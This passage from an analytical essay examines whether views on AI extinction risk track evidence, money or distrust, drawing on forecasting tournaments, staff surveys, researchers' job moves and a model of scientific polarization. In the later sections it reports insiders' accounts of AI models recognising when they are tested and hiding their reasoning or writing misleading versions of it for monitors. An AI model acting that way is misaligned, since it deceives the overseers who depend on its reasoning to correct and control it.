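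These scholars had an advantage over the AI forecasters because they could design an experiment together and see the result. The 22 participants in 2023 could only exchange arguments about events decades away. Their failure to converge is therefore roughly what one would expect from any group of committed opponents, and it gives no special reason to think that either the AI safety community or its critics are closed-minded. The two rates can't be compared directly, though, because Isch and colleagues relied on scholars' memories, while the AI study recorded everyone's estimates before and after the exchange.

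Newcomers are easier to persuade. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (Kestin and Soares, 2026) reports a survey of the audience at a Harvard book talk in March 2026. Soares, the president of MIRI and one of the five researchers in the question about changing minds, spoke for 13 minutes on why superhuman AI would probably kill everyone. The physicist Greg Kestin then raised common objections for him to answer for 35 minutes, before the audience asked questions. Of about 180 people present, 89 answered the same survey questions before and after the event.

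The audience was already worried before Soares spoke, with a median answer in the 40–60% range. Afterwards, the median rose to the 60–80% range and the mean rose from 50.5% to 56.9%. The question asked people to assume that companies would develop AI largely without interference, which probably raised their answers.

| Previous knowledge of the arguments | People | Raised their estimate | Lowered it | Average change |
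|---|---|---|---|---|
| A little | 15 | 60% | 0% | +12 points |
| A moderate amount | 31 | 39% | 10% | +10 points |
| A great deal | 32 | 22% | 3% | +3 points |
| Expert | 10 | 0% | 20% | −4 points |

People started with similar estimates regardless of how much they knew, so starting points don't explain why newcomers changed theirs more. One explanation is that people who had already read the case for AI catastrophe and accounted for it had no reason to change their estimates again. Another is that experienced people have a position to defend. The survey doesn't show which explanation is right. The experts were also self-described, and only two of the ten changed their answers.

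Some of the rise may also have come from politeness or social pressure, as Kestin and Soares acknowledge, although the survey was anonymous. Soares had an interest in the result, there was no opposing speaker, and a survey straight after a talk can't show whether the effect lasted a month. Still, an hour with a persuasive advocate moved newcomers by about 12 points, whereas eight weeks of argument moved the median sceptic by 0.02. If first impressions matter this much, a student who first learns about the subject in a safety reading group could end up with very different views from one who first learns about it from a sceptical professor. Both would then be harder to move, even if nobody had pressured them.

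### Whose forecasts have come true?

If one group had predicted recent events more accurately, that would be a reason to trust its later forecasts more. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong*, published in 2025, checked forecasts on the 38 of 172 tournament questions whose answers were known by then. Superforecasters were about as accurate as experts answering questions in their own field. The most and least accurate groups in the tournament differed by only 0.18 standard deviations, which could easily be due to chance.

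The experts did better on AI, although both groups underestimated it. The questions covered three tests of AI models (MATH, a set of competition problems; MMLU, exam questions from many subjects; and QuALITY, questions about long texts) and the International Mathematical Olympiad, where AI systems reached the gold-medal standard in July 2025. The figures are the probabilities that each group had given to what actually happened:

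| Result | Experts | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
| MATH score | 21.4% | 9.3% |
| MMLU score | 25% | 7.2% |
| QuALITY score | 43.5% | 20.1% |
| Olympiad gold by July 2025 | 8.6% | 2.3% |

The experts had thought each result two to four times as likely as the superforecasters had. If the four results were independent, multiplying these ratios would favour the experts' picture of AI progress by about 65 to 1. But all four reflect the same surge in the ability of language models, so they are closer to one piece of evidence than to four, and a factor of about 3 is more reasonable. The Olympiad question also counts too heavily in the experts' favour, because AI's success resolved it early, whereas a failure in 2025 would have left it open.

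Experts also expected faster change in climate technology, but they were wrong. Making a kilogram of hydrogen with renewable electricity cost $7.50 in 2024, while the median expert had predicted $3.50 and the median superforecaster $4.50. Specialists may generally expect their own field to move quickly, which would make the AI experts' success partly luck.

The Forecasting Research Institute found no link between participants' accuracy on the 38 questions and how dangerous they thought AI was. This evidence is limited, because participants were so similar in accuracy that a link would have been hard to detect. Still, neither side can claim to have the better forecasters. Individual forecasters of both kinds also failed to beat two simple rules, one assuming that nothing would change and the other that current trends would continue, which is a reason for caution about anyone's forecast for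 2100.

The AI specialists have therefore earned some extra trust about how fast AI will improve, but not about whether it will kill people. Speed matters to the dispute because the sceptics of 2023 relied on having a long time to prepare. But both groups already thought that powerful AI would almost certainly arrive this century. Even if they agreed on speed, they would still disagree about whether it would develop dangerous goals and whether society would respond in time.

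More of the tournament's questions will resolve in 2030, including whether Nick Bostrom will say by then that human-level AI exists. The experts gave that a 9% chance and the superforecasters 1%. Most of the 2023 cruxes also stay open until 2030. The METR question is open until the end of that year. The break-in by OpenAI's agents in 2026 doesn't settle it, because an evaluator would have to find all three abilities. The 2024 report doesn't include any later forecasts from the 22 participants, so it can't show whether three more years of AI progress have changed their minds.

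One event on their list seems to have happened already. In 2023 the worried group gave a 10% chance, and the sceptics 20%, that AI would solve new problems in mathematics by 2030, and it has since solved several. Both groups had forecast that this would barely change their estimates of AI risk. The sceptics expected their estimate to be 0.12% if it happened and 0.10% if it didn't, and the worried group expected to be slightly less worried, at 20% instead of 24%.

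## What surveys and changes of employer or mind show

Comparing people's opinions before and after they change jobs can help explain why employees tend to agree with their employers. If pay drives belief, a worried researcher who joins an AI company should become calmer, and might start worrying again after leaving. If selection explains the agreement, new employees should already have shared the company's view when they applied. If evidence drives belief, people at companies, universities and charities should change their views in the same direction at about the same time, when something surprising happens in AI. They could still disagree afterwards if they started with different priors.

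Suppose an engineer puts the chance of catastrophe from AI at 20% when she leaves a university for an AI company, and at 8% two years later. Her salary might have changed her mind, but so might two years of encouraging safety research. To tell these explanations apart, an investigator needs to know what other people believed over the same period. If the research was responsible, the estimates of her former colleagues at the university should have fallen too.

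### What people in different jobs believe

Katja Grace's 2023 survey of machine-learning researchers, the source of the 5% median, had 2,778 respondents, about 15% of those her team contacted. In February 2026, attendees of the Summit on Existential Security, an invitation-only meeting for leaders in the safety field, answered a similar question. Among the 59 who agreed to publish their answers, the median chance of human extinction or permanent disempowerment by 2100 was 25%, with answers ranging from 5% to 95%. The summit's question covered every cause, not only AI, which would have raised the answers a little.

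Selection and peer influence both predict a gap like this, since the summit's organisers invited people who already worked on threats to human survival.

The attendees' views on spending are a better test of whether they believe whatever brings them funding. If they exaggerated the danger of uncontrolled AI to attract grants, we would expect them to want more money spent on preventing it. On average, they slightly favoured spending less on that problem and strongly favoured more work on the risk of people using AI to seize power. Only 15% included technical safety research when choosing up to three fields that most needed extra resources. However, many attendees may work on policy, which ranked near the top. One critic also complained that the organisers had recommended memos emphasising the threat of people seizing power, although an organiser replied that many attendees had probably answered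 before reading them.

There is less evidence about the gap between industry and academia. The podcast study and Field's small survey both suggested that people in industry worry somewhat less than others, but comparing the two could miss a bias they share, since a professor of machine learning has a stake in AI's reputation even if no company pays her. *Visions, values, voices* (2025), a survey of more than 4,000 AI researchers by Cian O'Donovan and colleagues at University College London, found that 54% said AI's benefits outweigh its risks, compared with 13% of the British public.

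Anthropic's comparison of its staff with the public used much larger samples. According to Park's Korean summary of the study, *2030년까지 AI의 발전 기대에 대한 차이 연구* (2026), 1,334 employees from all departments answered an internal poll in August 2026, and 10,980 US adults from an online panel answered mostly the same questions. Anthropic had more than 5,000 employees by November, so perhaps a quarter of the staff took part. The public could answer "don't know", and the analysis left out the 12% to 21% who did so on each question. Employees could skip questions but had no "don't know" option.

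| | US adults | Anthropic staff |
|---|---|---|
| Share of their own working time that AI could cover by 2030 (average) | 28% | 75% |
| People who say AI cuts the time for a suitable task to a quarter or less | 26% | 59% |
| US economic growth in 2030 implied by their answers (median) | 5.4% | 17.1% |

The first row covers only adults with jobs, and the second only those who use AI at work. The growth figures come from putting each person's answers into Anthropic's economic model.

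The questions were about AI's abilities and economic effects, so the answers can't show whether Anthropic's staff fear catastrophe more than other people do. The answers do help explain why the staff expect such fast progress. Sacher and colleagues found that the two groups largely agreed about what AI could already do. In both groups, people who expected AI to do more of their own work also expected higher unemployment, and the link was about equally strong. The groups therefore seem to reason about jobs in much the same way but start from different expectations of what AI will be able to do.

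Those expectations could come from experience. Wilmers, Catipon and colleagues (2026), in *How employment is changing at Anthropic*, report that by August, AI agents were working six hours for every hour that employees worked. They also followed individual employees over time and found that output rose as people adopted new AI tools, so the staff had reason to believe the tools helped. But the employees also own shares that will be worth more if AI improves quickly, and Anthropic carried out both studies. It would be fairer to compare their expectations with those of people who use AI just as heavily but have no stake in an AI company.

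Repeated surveys provide a rough test of how people respond to evidence. OpenAI released ChatGPT and GPT-4 between Grace's surveys of 2022 and 2023. The median date by which researchers expected machines to outperform humans at every task moved from 2060 to 2047, but the median chance of an outcome as bad as extinction stayed at 5%. The surveys had different respondents, so they can't show how any individual's view changed. But the results suggest that researchers took the new systems as evidence about how fast AI would improve and not about how dangerous it would be, much as participants in the 2023 debate did with their cruxes.

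### Hinton, Bengio and LeCun

Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio and Yann LeCun shared the 2018 Turing Award, computing's highest honour, for their work on neural networks. All three understood the science and saw the same new systems in 2022 and 2023. Hinton and Bengio became much more worried that AI could cause human extinction, while LeCun did not.

Hinton had worked at Google for ten years when he left in May 2023, aged 75. He said he wanted to talk about the dangers of AI without considering how his words affected Google, and that the company had acted responsibly. He had recently abandoned his belief that AI more intelligent than people was at least 30 to 50 years away. One reason was that thousands of copies of an AI model can learn different things and share them almost immediately, which human brains can't do. He also noticed that language models hold far more knowledge than a person,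 with far fewer connections.

Hinton says he changed his mind while Google was still paying him, which counts against the idea that pay determines belief. But someone who knew only his public statements might have concluded that he changed his mind because he left. Working at Google may have affected what he felt free to say without affecting what he thought. Leaving was also easier at his age than it would have been for a 30-year-old with the same worries and a career to lose.

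Bengio changed his mind without changing employer. In 2023 he explained that he had known the arguments for years and had read *Human Compatible*, a 2019 book on the dangers of AI by the computer scientist Stuart Russell. He had thought that human-level AI was probably decades or even centuries away, until ChatGPT made him revise that estimate. He also described a psychological obstacle, since researchers want to feel good about their work and find it painful to think that it could do great harm.

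By Bengio's account, new evidence changed his mind, but a motive had made him slower to accept the argument. He may be judging his former self too harshly, since people tend to look for flaws in the reasoning behind opinions they have given up. Money is unlikely to have prompted the change, because he founded LawZero, a non-profit that tries to build safer AI, in 2025, two years after he began warning the public. LawZero started with about $30 million from donors including Jaan Tallinn, so he now has a conflict of interest that he didn't have when he changed his mind.

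LeCun joined Facebook, now Meta, in 2013 and left at the end of 2025 to start his own AI company. If Meta's money had been all that stopped him from worrying about extinction, he should have become more worried after leaving. He hasn't joined the people warning of extinction, though in interviews since then he has criticised Meta's management and its reliance on language models, which he had long considered a dead end for reaching human-level intelligence. This is only weak evidence against the influence of money, because he now has a start-up to promote. He has also mocked fears of extinction for years, so changing his mind would be embarrassing regardless of who employed him.

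Although Hinton worked for a company and Bengio for a university, they changed their minds within months of each other, as one would expect if evidence had persuaded them. But they are old friends, so one may have influenced the other. LeCun's reaction also fits this explanation if he started out thinking that superintelligence was much less likely to arrive soon. He thought language models lacked something essential to intelligence, so their success gave him less reason to change that estimate.

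### Moves between safety research and industry

Daniel Kokotajlo, the lead author of *AI 2027*, worked for AI safety research groups before he joined OpenAI in 2022. He resigned in April 2024 because he no longer trusted the company to act responsibly as it approached human-level AI. He refused to sign its non-disparagement agreement, which he expected to cost him shares worth about $1.7 million, roughly 85% of his family's wealth, though OpenAI later let him keep them. In June 2024 he put the chance that AI would destroy or catastrophically harm humanity at 70%.

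Kokotajlo owned OpenAI shares for two years without becoming optimistic, and he was ready to lose most of his money to keep his freedom to criticise. This is strong evidence that he was sincere but much weaker evidence that he was right, because he was already forecasting dramatic progress in AI before OpenAI hired him. His time there seems to have changed his opinion of the company more than his opinion of the danger.

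Matthew Barnett, Tamay Besiroglu and Ege Erdil worked at Epoch AI, which gets much of its money from Coefficient Giving, before launching Mechanize in April 2025. The company makes training tasks for AI agents and aims eventually to automate all work. Some effective altruists felt betrayed because the founders had learned about AI progress through work funded by a safety donor and were now trying to speed that progress up.

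In September 2023, more than 18 months before the launch, Barnett published an essay arguing that an indefinite pause in AI development could do serious harm. A critic might say that the founders decided AI was safe once they could profit from it, but at least in Barnett's case, the opinion came before the company. He also published the essay while working for an organisation that relied on a donor worried about AI catastrophe, so the donor's money had not made him agree. He may already have been thinking about starting a business, though, and one founder's essay can't show what the other two believed.

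### Jacob Coxon's resignation

In September 2026, Jacob Coxon, an Anthropic researcher who had previously worked at OpenAI, resigned and accused both companies of gambling with people's lives. His post had more than 115 million views within about a day. Axios' *Anthropic insiders warn AI could kill all humans* (2026) reports his claim that the people developing AI sincerely think it might wipe out humanity before 2030. He said this was not a marketing stunt, and that many executives and senior researchers sounded calmer in the press than in private.

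Coxon left Anthropic after four months, two months before his shares would have vested, according to Axios' *Anthropic whistleblower gave up his equity to leave the company* (2026). Supporters took this as proof that he meant what he said. Fortune (2026) commented that giving up the shares protected him from the charge that he stood to make millions from the company. If he had wanted both money and publicity, he could have waited two months and posted the same message. He kept shares in OpenAI, a competitor that could gain from damage to Anthropic, but he criticised OpenAI just as harshly.

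Some critics still thought the post was part of a publicity campaign, as Ough (2026) recounts in *Welcome to the AI doom wars*. Ben Goertzel, who has spent decades trying to build human-level AI, argued instead that Coxon was already convinced of the danger when he joined Anthropic, so his alarm did not come from working there. On this view, Coxon is an example of selection, and his resignation gives outsiders little evidence about Anthropic's models.

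Coxon's own account partly supports Goertzel. He told Axios that he had not seen Anthropic compromise safety to beat its competitors but worried about what the race might make it do later, so he was not exposing misconduct. But he did describe things he had seen at work, such as models recognising when researchers were testing them, which he called "a daily fact" of the job. Someone can take a job believing AI is dangerous and then discover that the people in charge have less control than he had hoped. Finding out whether that happened to Coxon would require knowing how dangerous he thought AI was before he joined either company.

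If a company employs many worried people, one resignation is weak evidence of danger, even if the person resigning is sincere. Suppose 300 Anthropic employees are worried enough to consider quitting in public, and each has a 1% chance of doing so in a given year if nothing alarming is happening inside the company and a 3% chance if something is. The chance of at least one public resignation is 95% in the first case and almost 100% in the second, so seeing one should hardly change anyone's mind. The number of resignations would be far more informative, because three would be typical in the first case and nine in the second.

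Insiders have also raised false alarms before. In *Anthropic Just Threatened to Kill Billions of People. This Is Not Okay*, Newport recalls hearing in 2023 about a former OpenAI engineer who was certain that the company was months away from AI that would rapidly improve itself. The reaction of Coxon's colleagues shocked Newport more. Evan Hubinger, who leads Anthropic's alignment research, replied that Coxon was correct and put the chance of AI killing everyone within the next decade above 10%. *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that Hubinger also said Anthropic had no plan yet.

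Hubinger kept his job. He and Coxon seem to agree that the danger is serious but disagree about whether a worried person should work at Anthropic. A study that recorded only who left would put them in opposite groups, although their beliefs about the risk may be almost the same.

### Warnings from people who stayed

Aidan Clark, a vice-president of research at OpenAI, posted his own doubts a few hours before Coxon's message, so he can't have been reacting to it. He wrote that he was asking himself for the first time whether AI was moving too fast, and that he wasn't sure, according to Slashdot's *AI Insiders Issue New Warnings* (2026). His comment is a better example of a changed mind than Coxon's, because he had a senior job to protect and said the doubt was new.

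On 24 November 2026, Axios reported that many employees at Anthropic and OpenAI no longer believed their companies' strongest unreleased models could be released safely (Mills, 2026). *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* relied on more than two dozen people familiar with the debates inside the companies. They said the models had been difficult or impossible to control in some internal tests, and that the most advanced ones sometimes hid their reasoning or wrote a misleading version of it for the people monitoring them. Some insiders thought researchers could fix these problems, while others wanted the companies to stop training new models.

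The report appeared five days after Anthropic's shares began trading, when most employees could not yet sell theirs. If pay determined their beliefs, they should have been finding reasons to think the models were safe. A company would hardly want its own staff to call for an end to training, even if it might like people to think its product is too powerful to sell. The alarm also arose at two rival companies as their models improved, as we would expect if it were a response to evidence.

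However, nobody knows how many employees hold these views. Even if 25 of the sources had worked at Anthropic, they would have been only about 0.5% of its staff. Some of those 25 may have described what many colleagues thought, but people who are alarmed have more reason to talk to a reporter than people who aren't. Employees of the two companies also mix socially, so their opinions are not independent. And a model can be too dangerous to release because it would help criminals break into computers, even if it isn't likely to cause human extinction.

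Both companies defended their approach. OpenAI told Mills that it had adopted safety requirements that could slow its releases. Anthropic said it might hold back even if doing so hurt the company, and that keeping a model in-house doesn't make it safe.

An anonymous survey of staff at both companies, repeated every few months, would be much better evidence than interviews. Anthropic has already gotten more than a thousand employees to answer questions about AI's future, so it could ask them about catastrophe too.

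Most of Anthropic's early employees came from the AI safety community, as Nolan (2026) reports in *Inside Anthropic's culture clash*, and many belonged to the EA movement. If selection explains employees' views, the earliest employees should therefore be more worried about AI than recent ones. The earliest employees are also likely to own the most valuable shares, so if money makes people complacent, they should have become calmer since they joined. A survey could test both predictions by recording when people joined, what they believed at the time and how much stock they owned.

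### What a fair sample would look like

These stories are about people who are famous or whose departures made news. Suppose 1,000 people leave AI companies in a year. Fifty have become more worried about catastrophe, 50 less worried, and the other 900 haven't changed their minds. If journalists write about 20 of the more worried people and one of the less worried, readers will think that working at an AI company almost always makes people more afraid, even though equal numbers became more and less worried.

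Publicity can also distort the picture of who leaves and why. Futurism's *Doom and Gloom* suggests that some people announce their resignations to clear their names or advertise a new start-up. Others leave quietly, such as Tom Cunningham, an economics researcher at OpenAI who accused the company in an internal message of turning his team into a propaganda arm. The departures that make headlines are not always about catastrophe. Global News reports that Zoë Hitzig left OpenAI over its advertising plans in the same week that Mrinank Sharma, who led safeguards research at Anthropic, resigned.

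A fair study would start with a complete list of people who joined or left AI companies, safety organisations and university departments during a fixed period, including those who never spoke in public. It would record their estimates of AI risk before they moved and for several years afterwards, and keep the answers anonymous. It would also record each person's pay, shares and reasons for moving.

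The study would also need a comparison group, because people who choose a job differ from those who don't. Applicants who narrowly missed being hired would be a good choice. If new employees' average estimate of the chance of catastrophe fell from 20% to 12% over two years, while the rejected applicants' average fell from 20% to 17%, the job would account for about five points of the employees' fall. News and research that reached everyone would probably account for the other three.

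Even then, the five points might come from money, colleagues or inside information. Investigators could separate these causes by looking at changes that employees didn't choose. When a company's share price jumps, an employee's wealth changes more than her knowledge of AI, so a fall in her estimate soon afterwards would suggest that money was affecting her judgement. Being shown a restricted model changes what an employee knows without changing the shares she holds. Layoffs would also help, because people laid off to cut costs didn't leave over their beliefs about AI.

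## How accusations of bad motives deepen the divide

Accusations of bad motives give people a reason to reject evidence before they look at it. Even a perfect study of people who change jobs would persuade only readers who trusted whoever ran it. A company engineer might dismiss the results if a safety group had paid for the study, and a safety researcher might do the same if Anthropic had.

### How honest people stop listening

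*Scientific Polarization* (O'Connor and Weatherall, 2017) uses a mathematical model to show that distrust can split a group even if all its members are honest, want the same thing and see the same evidence. Its real-life example is Lyme disease, an infection that people catch from ticks. Most doctors think that a short course of antibiotics cures it and that patients who stay ill have some other problem. A minority believe the infection can persist and treat it with antibiotics for much longer. Both groups want patients to recover, but the majority think the minority are quacks, and the minority think the majority serve the insurance industry. By the 1990s Allen Steere, the doctor who first identified the disease, was receiving death threats from patients.

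In the model, scientists choose between two options, such as an old treatment and a new one. Everyone knows the old treatment works half the time. The new one is better, but the scientists know only that it is either slightly better or slightly worse. They start with random beliefs about it, use whichever treatment they think is better, and tell everyone their results. If they trust one another completely, they always end up agreeing, usually on the better treatment.

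O'Connor and Weatherall then made trust depend on agreement. Suppose Ian reports a result to Jill, who isn't sure his report is accurate. She uses a formula known as Jeffrey's rule, which averages what she would believe in each case:

new belief = (belief if the result is real × confidence that it is real) + (belief if it isn't real × doubt that it is real)

Her confidence in the report falls as the gap between her belief and Ian's grows. In the version of the model where people ignore anyone they don't trust, the algebra simplifies to:

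new belief = old belief + trust × (belief with full trust − old belief)

trust = 1 − m × gap, or zero if that is negative

The number m sets how quickly trust falls as disagreement grows. If m is 2, a gap of 50 percentage points is enough for Jill to ignore Ian completely.

In one example, m is 2 and the new treatment works 60% of the time if it is better and 40% if it is worse. Ian thinks there is a 60% chance that it is better, Jill thinks 30%, and their colleague Kim thinks 20%. Only Ian is confident enough to try it, and seven of his first ten patients recover. He then treats ten more with the same success.

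| | Ian | Jill | Kim |
|---|---|---|---|
| At the start | 60% | 30% | 20% |
| After Ian's first ten patients | 88% | 45% | 27% |
| After his next ten | 97% | 50% | 27% |

If Jill fully trusted Ian, his first result would have taken her to 68%, but she gives it only 40% of its full weight. Kim gives it 20%. She is then 61 points away from Ian and ignores him, so his second result doesn't move her. But Jill is now just over 50% and starts using the new treatment herself. If seven of her first ten patients recover too, Kim will move to about 48%, because she still trusts Jill. Someone in the middle can pass on evidence that Kim would never accept from Ian.

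In O'Connor and Weatherall's model, m sets how quickly trust falls as the gap between two people's beliefs grows, and people ignore anyone for whom m × gap is at least 1. Two permanent camps form when everyone in one is more than 99% sure the new treatment is better, while everyone in the other prefers the old one and is far enough away to ignore them. This can't happen if m is 1 or less, although at 1 the group still takes two or three times as long to agree as it would with full trust. When m is 1.1, someone who is 4% sure the new treatment is better will ignore someone who is 99% sure. O'Connor and Weatherall simulated groups of 2 to 20 scientists with values of m from 0 to 3. Half of the simulations ended in permanent camps, 40% in agreement on the better treatment and 10% in agreement on the worse one. They warn that these shares depend heavily on the settings. Greater distrust also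 left more scientists believing in the worse treatment.

In a harsher version, Jill trusts Ian so little that his good news makes her more pessimistic. The camps then drift apart until one is above 99% and the other below 1%. Accusations of bad motives encourage this kind of reasoning about AI. If people think companies invent dangers to sell their products, a new warning may reassure them. A safety report may likewise alarm people who think companies hide dangers.

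The model fits some parts of the AI dispute better than others. Yann LeCun and Roman Yampolskiy, who put the risk at below 1% and 99%, would ignore each other if m were only slightly above 1. But the two groups of forecasters in 2023 finished about 20 points apart, so m would have to be 5 for them to ignore each other, which is higher than any value in these simulations. Distrust of this kind therefore probably doesn't explain why they changed their estimates so little after eight weeks of argument. The model also assumes that the believers are right, but nobody knows which side of the AI dispute is right.

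### The political campaign against effective altruism

In November 2025 David Sacks, a venture capitalist who was then President Trump's adviser on AI, blamed Americans' distrust of AI on a "Doomer Industrial Complex" of EA billionaires. *You don't hate AI because of genuine dislike* (Roytburg, 2025), an article in Fortune, reports that he relied on Nirit Weiss-Blatt's map of safety funding. He also cited polling in which 83% of people in China, but only 39% in the United States, thought AI's benefits outweighed its harms, and attributed the difference to "propaganda money". The two countries differ in so many other ways that this comparison provides almost no evidence about the donors' influence.

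Open Philanthropy replied that it supports nonpartisan work and that leaders across the political spectrum share its view of the risks. Matthew Adelstein, a student who writes about EA, pointed out that most people were worried about cheating, bias and losing their jobs, not the dangers EA's donors emphasise. He added that a belief isn't wrong because some rich people hold it. Sacks soon faced a similar accusation when the New York Times reported on his business interests. According to Gizmodo, he accused the newspaper of repeatedly changing its story to try to prove he had a conflict of interest, while Marc Andreessen praised him as a selfless volunteer.

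The accusations multiplied after Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic in September 2026. Parker Thayer, a researcher, called Coxon's post the start of a sophisticated operation to help Democrats regulate AI, and Elon Musk replied that somebody had been preparing the "psy op" for a long time. According to Ough, Thayer's evidence was that people worried about AI had spread the post within minutes and belonged to the same funding networks as the AI companies. But those people would have shared such a post eagerly even if nobody had organised them, so their speed is weak evidence of a plan.

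Government officials soon joined in. The Pentagon posted the slogan "Americanism, not effective altruism", and Forlini reports that Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth complained of the movement's "sanctimonious rhetoric". Emil Michael, the Pentagon's head of research and engineering, called the movement's ideology "dangerous". *Who is behind the AI safety backlash?* (Johnston, 2026) reports that the White House shared the slogan at about the time that Trump called fears of AI taking over the world "a HOAX".

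Some of the attacks had little to do with AI. The Foundation for Freedom Online's *The Emerging AI Safety Blob* (2026) described safety experts as a partisan class posing as neutral, and compared them to the researchers who had campaigned against disinformation on social media. Its complaints about METR, which tests AI models for dangerous abilities, included the chief executive's support for open borders. That opinion has no bearing on whether METR's tests are accurate, but it could affect who believes them.

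*Endogenous Epistemic Factionalization* (2018) extends the distrust model to people who hold several beliefs and use all of them to decide whose evidence to trust. Unrelated beliefs can then become linked, even if everyone is trying to find the truth. For example, a conservative might discount METR's results because he disagrees with its chief executive about immigration, while a progressive who agrees with the chief executive might trust them more. If enough people did this, a person's vote would start to predict their opinion of AI risk, even though neither group had examined the evidence.

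Johnston, writing in Model Republic, used AI tools and keyword searches to collect more than 10,000 X posts from September's backlash and sorted them into nine lines of attack. These included calling EA a "doomer cult", linking AI safety to the "woke left" and criticising METR. All nine increased sharply after Coxon's resignation. Johnston traced much of the activity to an overlapping network that included the White House, Andreessen Horowitz, and political groups with industry ties such as Leading the Future and Innovation Council Action. The network also included *All-In*, a podcast with links to Innovation Council Action.

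Johnston concedes that many well-funded groups are trying to spread their message about AI risk, and that they deserve scepticism like any other powerful interest. Johnston also acknowledges that some of the most active critics have no known ties to the industry, including a few on the left who think the fears are hype.

The analysis shows that people with a commercial or political stake helped spread the attacks. It has much the same weakness as Thayer's, because a famous resignation would produce a sudden burst of criticism even if nobody coordinated it. Johnston also selected accounts because they were promoting the attacks, so the sample can't show how much of the public's scepticism came from them. Running the same search on the accounts that praised Coxon would show whether they were any less connected to one another.

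The administration was less dismissive of AI risk in its policies than in its slogans. On 29 September, two weeks after the Pentagon's post, Trump signed a set of voluntary safety commitments with AI companies. In October a new government task force held its first meeting and ordered a report on AI risks, including losing control of models. Hashim and Irwin (2026), in *Leading the Future stumbles as pro-safety PACs gain ground*, report that the task force asked Emil Michael to set up a system for reporting AI incidents. Officials can evidently dislike effective altruists and still think some AI risks need attention.

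### Are views of AI risk becoming partisan?

Most Americans in both parties think the danger from AI is real. In a Politico poll of 2,064 adults in mid-September 2026, 63% saw at least a moderate risk that advanced AI could destroy humanity. The Express Tribune's *Majority of Americans see risk AI could destroy humanity* (2026) reports that 17% thought it almost certain, 20% called the risk significant and 26% called it moderate. About half thought AI leaders who warn of extinction are sincere, while 26% thought the warnings were marketing.

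A single poll can't show that concern has grown since the administration began its attacks, though Forlini cites the 63% as a sign that it has. The pollsters also finished their interviews on 15 September, when the attacks had barely started.

The difference between the parties depends on the question. *The Majority of Americans Are Now Terrified of AI* (Landymore, 2026) describes a poll in which Trump and Harris voters were equally likely to think that AI would almost certainly destroy humanity, but differed over whether to pause its development. *Most adults think AI is developing too fast* (Labow, 2026) reports a wider gap in an AP-NORC poll later in September, which asked about the speed of development. The gap was also wide in YouGov's *Many Americans expect big benefits from AI but concerns are rising quickly* (2026), which covered AI's risks in general.

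| Opinion, September 2026 | Democrats or Harris voters | Republicans or Trump voters |
|---|---|---|
| At least a moderate risk that AI destroys humanity (The Express Tribune) | 70% | 60% |
| Companies should pause development (The Express Tribune) | 58% | 44% |
| AI is developing too fast (Labow) | 76% | 54% |
| AI's risks are very serious (YouGov) | 53% | 29% |

Differences in wording and sampling make it risky to compare the rows closely. Even so, the smallest gap is on the question closest to the experts' dispute. The other questions also involve opinions about jobs, the environment, competition with other countries and how well Trump is handling AI. Goddard (2026) reports in *China Fears Drive Polarization On AI Regulations* that many Americans, and Trump's voters in particular, want to stay ahead of China even though they recognise the danger.

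The best evidence that the parties are moving apart comes from a question YouGov has asked more than once. In 2023, 42% of liberals and 45% of conservatives were concerned that AI could end humanity, according to YouGov's *Liberals are increasingly likely to worry about AI ending humanity*. By 2026, the figures were 61% and 44%. Liberals had gone from 3 points below conservatives to 17 points above them, almost entirely because liberals had become more worried.

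The attacks on EA may have kept conservatives from becoming as worried as liberals, but the figures fit other explanations too. A Democrat was president in 2023 and a Republican in 2026, and people tend to worry more about a powerful technology when they distrust the government in charge of it. Many liberals also came to dislike technology executives over those years. If the party in power is the main cause, conservatives should become more worried, and liberals less, under the next Democratic president. If the attacks are the main cause, conservatives who saw them should trust safety researchers less than similar conservatives who did not.

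Voters do not yet clearly favor either party on AI. *Voters give edge to GOP over Dems on AI* (Rothschild, 2026) reports that a New York Times/Siena poll in mid-September gave Republicans a small lead on which party would handle AI better. Two weeks later, AP-NORC found 23% choosing the Democrats, 21% the Republicans and 39% neither. Labow also reports that similar shares of both parties want the government to make human control of AI a priority. Such agreement can disappear, as it did on climate change, where American voters came to disagree by party about whether the planet was warming as well as about what to do.

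### In defence of following the money

People who accuse the safety movement of hidden motives can reply that they are only asking who paid for what. Readers need that information to judge how much weight to give a statement, and some groups have withheld it. For example, Shazeda Ahmed reported the forum advice to leave out links with EA. On the other side, Johnston describes Alliance for the Future, which opposes AI regulation, as a "dark-money" group, meaning one that doesn't reveal its donors.

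The money now funds election campaigns as well as research. Leading the Future reported no new donations in the third quarter of 2026, while groups favouring AI safety have become a major source of campaign funds, according to Hashim and Irwin. Voters who see an advertisement about AI have good reason to want to know which side paid for it.

O'Connor and Weatherall don't recommend trusting everybody. The tobacco industry's research committee selectively shared misleading results, and anyone who gave those results full weight made a mistake. In an earlier model by Bennett Holman and Justin Bruner, one member of a scientific community always produces results that favour the worse option, and the others reach better conclusions if they can learn to discount that member.

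Scrutiny of this kind works best when it is specific. Thayer pointed out that the safety donors Dustin Moskovitz and Jaan Tallinn are also investors in Anthropic. Anyone can check this, and it is a good reason to look carefully at what their grantees write about the company. In the model's terms, it lowers trust in a few sources. Musk's "psy op" charge is much broader and raises m for a whole camp, because it gives his followers a reason to ignore everyone who is worried about AI, including professors who have never received a grant from Moskovitz or Tallinn.

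O'Connor and Weatherall suggest that scientists should be wary of sources whose results keep differing from everyone else's, rather than sources whose beliefs differ from their own. This approach would have exposed the tobacco committee, but it could also silence a lone researcher who was right. For disputes like the one over Lyme disease, they propose asking a neutral group to review all the evidence, in the hope that both camps would trust it more than they trust each other.

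Most Americans seem to want something similar for AI. Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) found that 86% supported independent safety standards for AI companies. The government could appoint the reviewers, but Political Wire's *Most Say Trump, Congress Don’t Take AI Risks Seriously* (2026) reports that most voters think neither the administration nor Congress takes AI's risks seriously enough. METR was also an obvious candidate, because it publishes detailed tests that people can examine whatever they think about extinction. Now that its critics have called it partisan, many conservatives may ignore its results, much as Kim ignored Ian's, and will need to hear the same evidence from somebody they still trust.

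## How far to discount a belief because of who holds it

A safety researcher may live on grants from a donor who is worried about AI, and an executive who says the risk is low may own shares in an AI company. How far a reader should discount their beliefs for this depends on whether they give reasons the reader can check. If an engineer says a bridge will fall because its cables carry twice their rated load, anyone with the drawings can repeat the calculation, and it makes no difference that she sells cables. If she says only that the bridge worries her, the reader has to rely on her judgement and honesty, so it does matter that she sells cables.

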